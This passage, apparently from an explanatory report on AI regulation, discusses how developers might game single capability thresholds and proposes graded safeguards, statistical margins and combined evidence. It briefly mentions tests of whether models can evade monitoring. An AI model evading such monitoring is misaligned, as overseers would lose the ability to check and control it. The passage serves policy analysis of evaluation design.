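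### Decisions that do not turn on one threshold

Regulators and developers could also reduce the reward for a narrow pass. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute should be used only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations can then help determine the safeguards. A developer just under the threshold would still avoid that closer look, but one just over it would not automatically face the strictest rules.

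Safeguards could also increase in several small steps. If one large step were split into five equally expensive ones, a developer would gain only a fifth as much by landing just below any of them. Another option is to allow for chance by accepting a score only if it is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. On the 48-question test, a model would then have to score below about 48 per cent instead of 60. With 480 questions the limit would be about 56 per cent, so developers would have a reason to run longer tests. However, they would still have a fixed value to aim for and could retest until they reached it.

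Relying on a single measure can also push developers towards risks it doesn't capture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers might respond by building smaller models and training them more heavily after pretraining, which could be less safe. Kaplan prefers combining a general capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

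Basing a decision on several kinds of evidence makes it harder to manipulate through one score, but it also gives the developer more discretion. A written rule for weighing the evidence, fixed before testing, would limit that discretion if it were specific enough for an auditor to notice when the developer had broken it.
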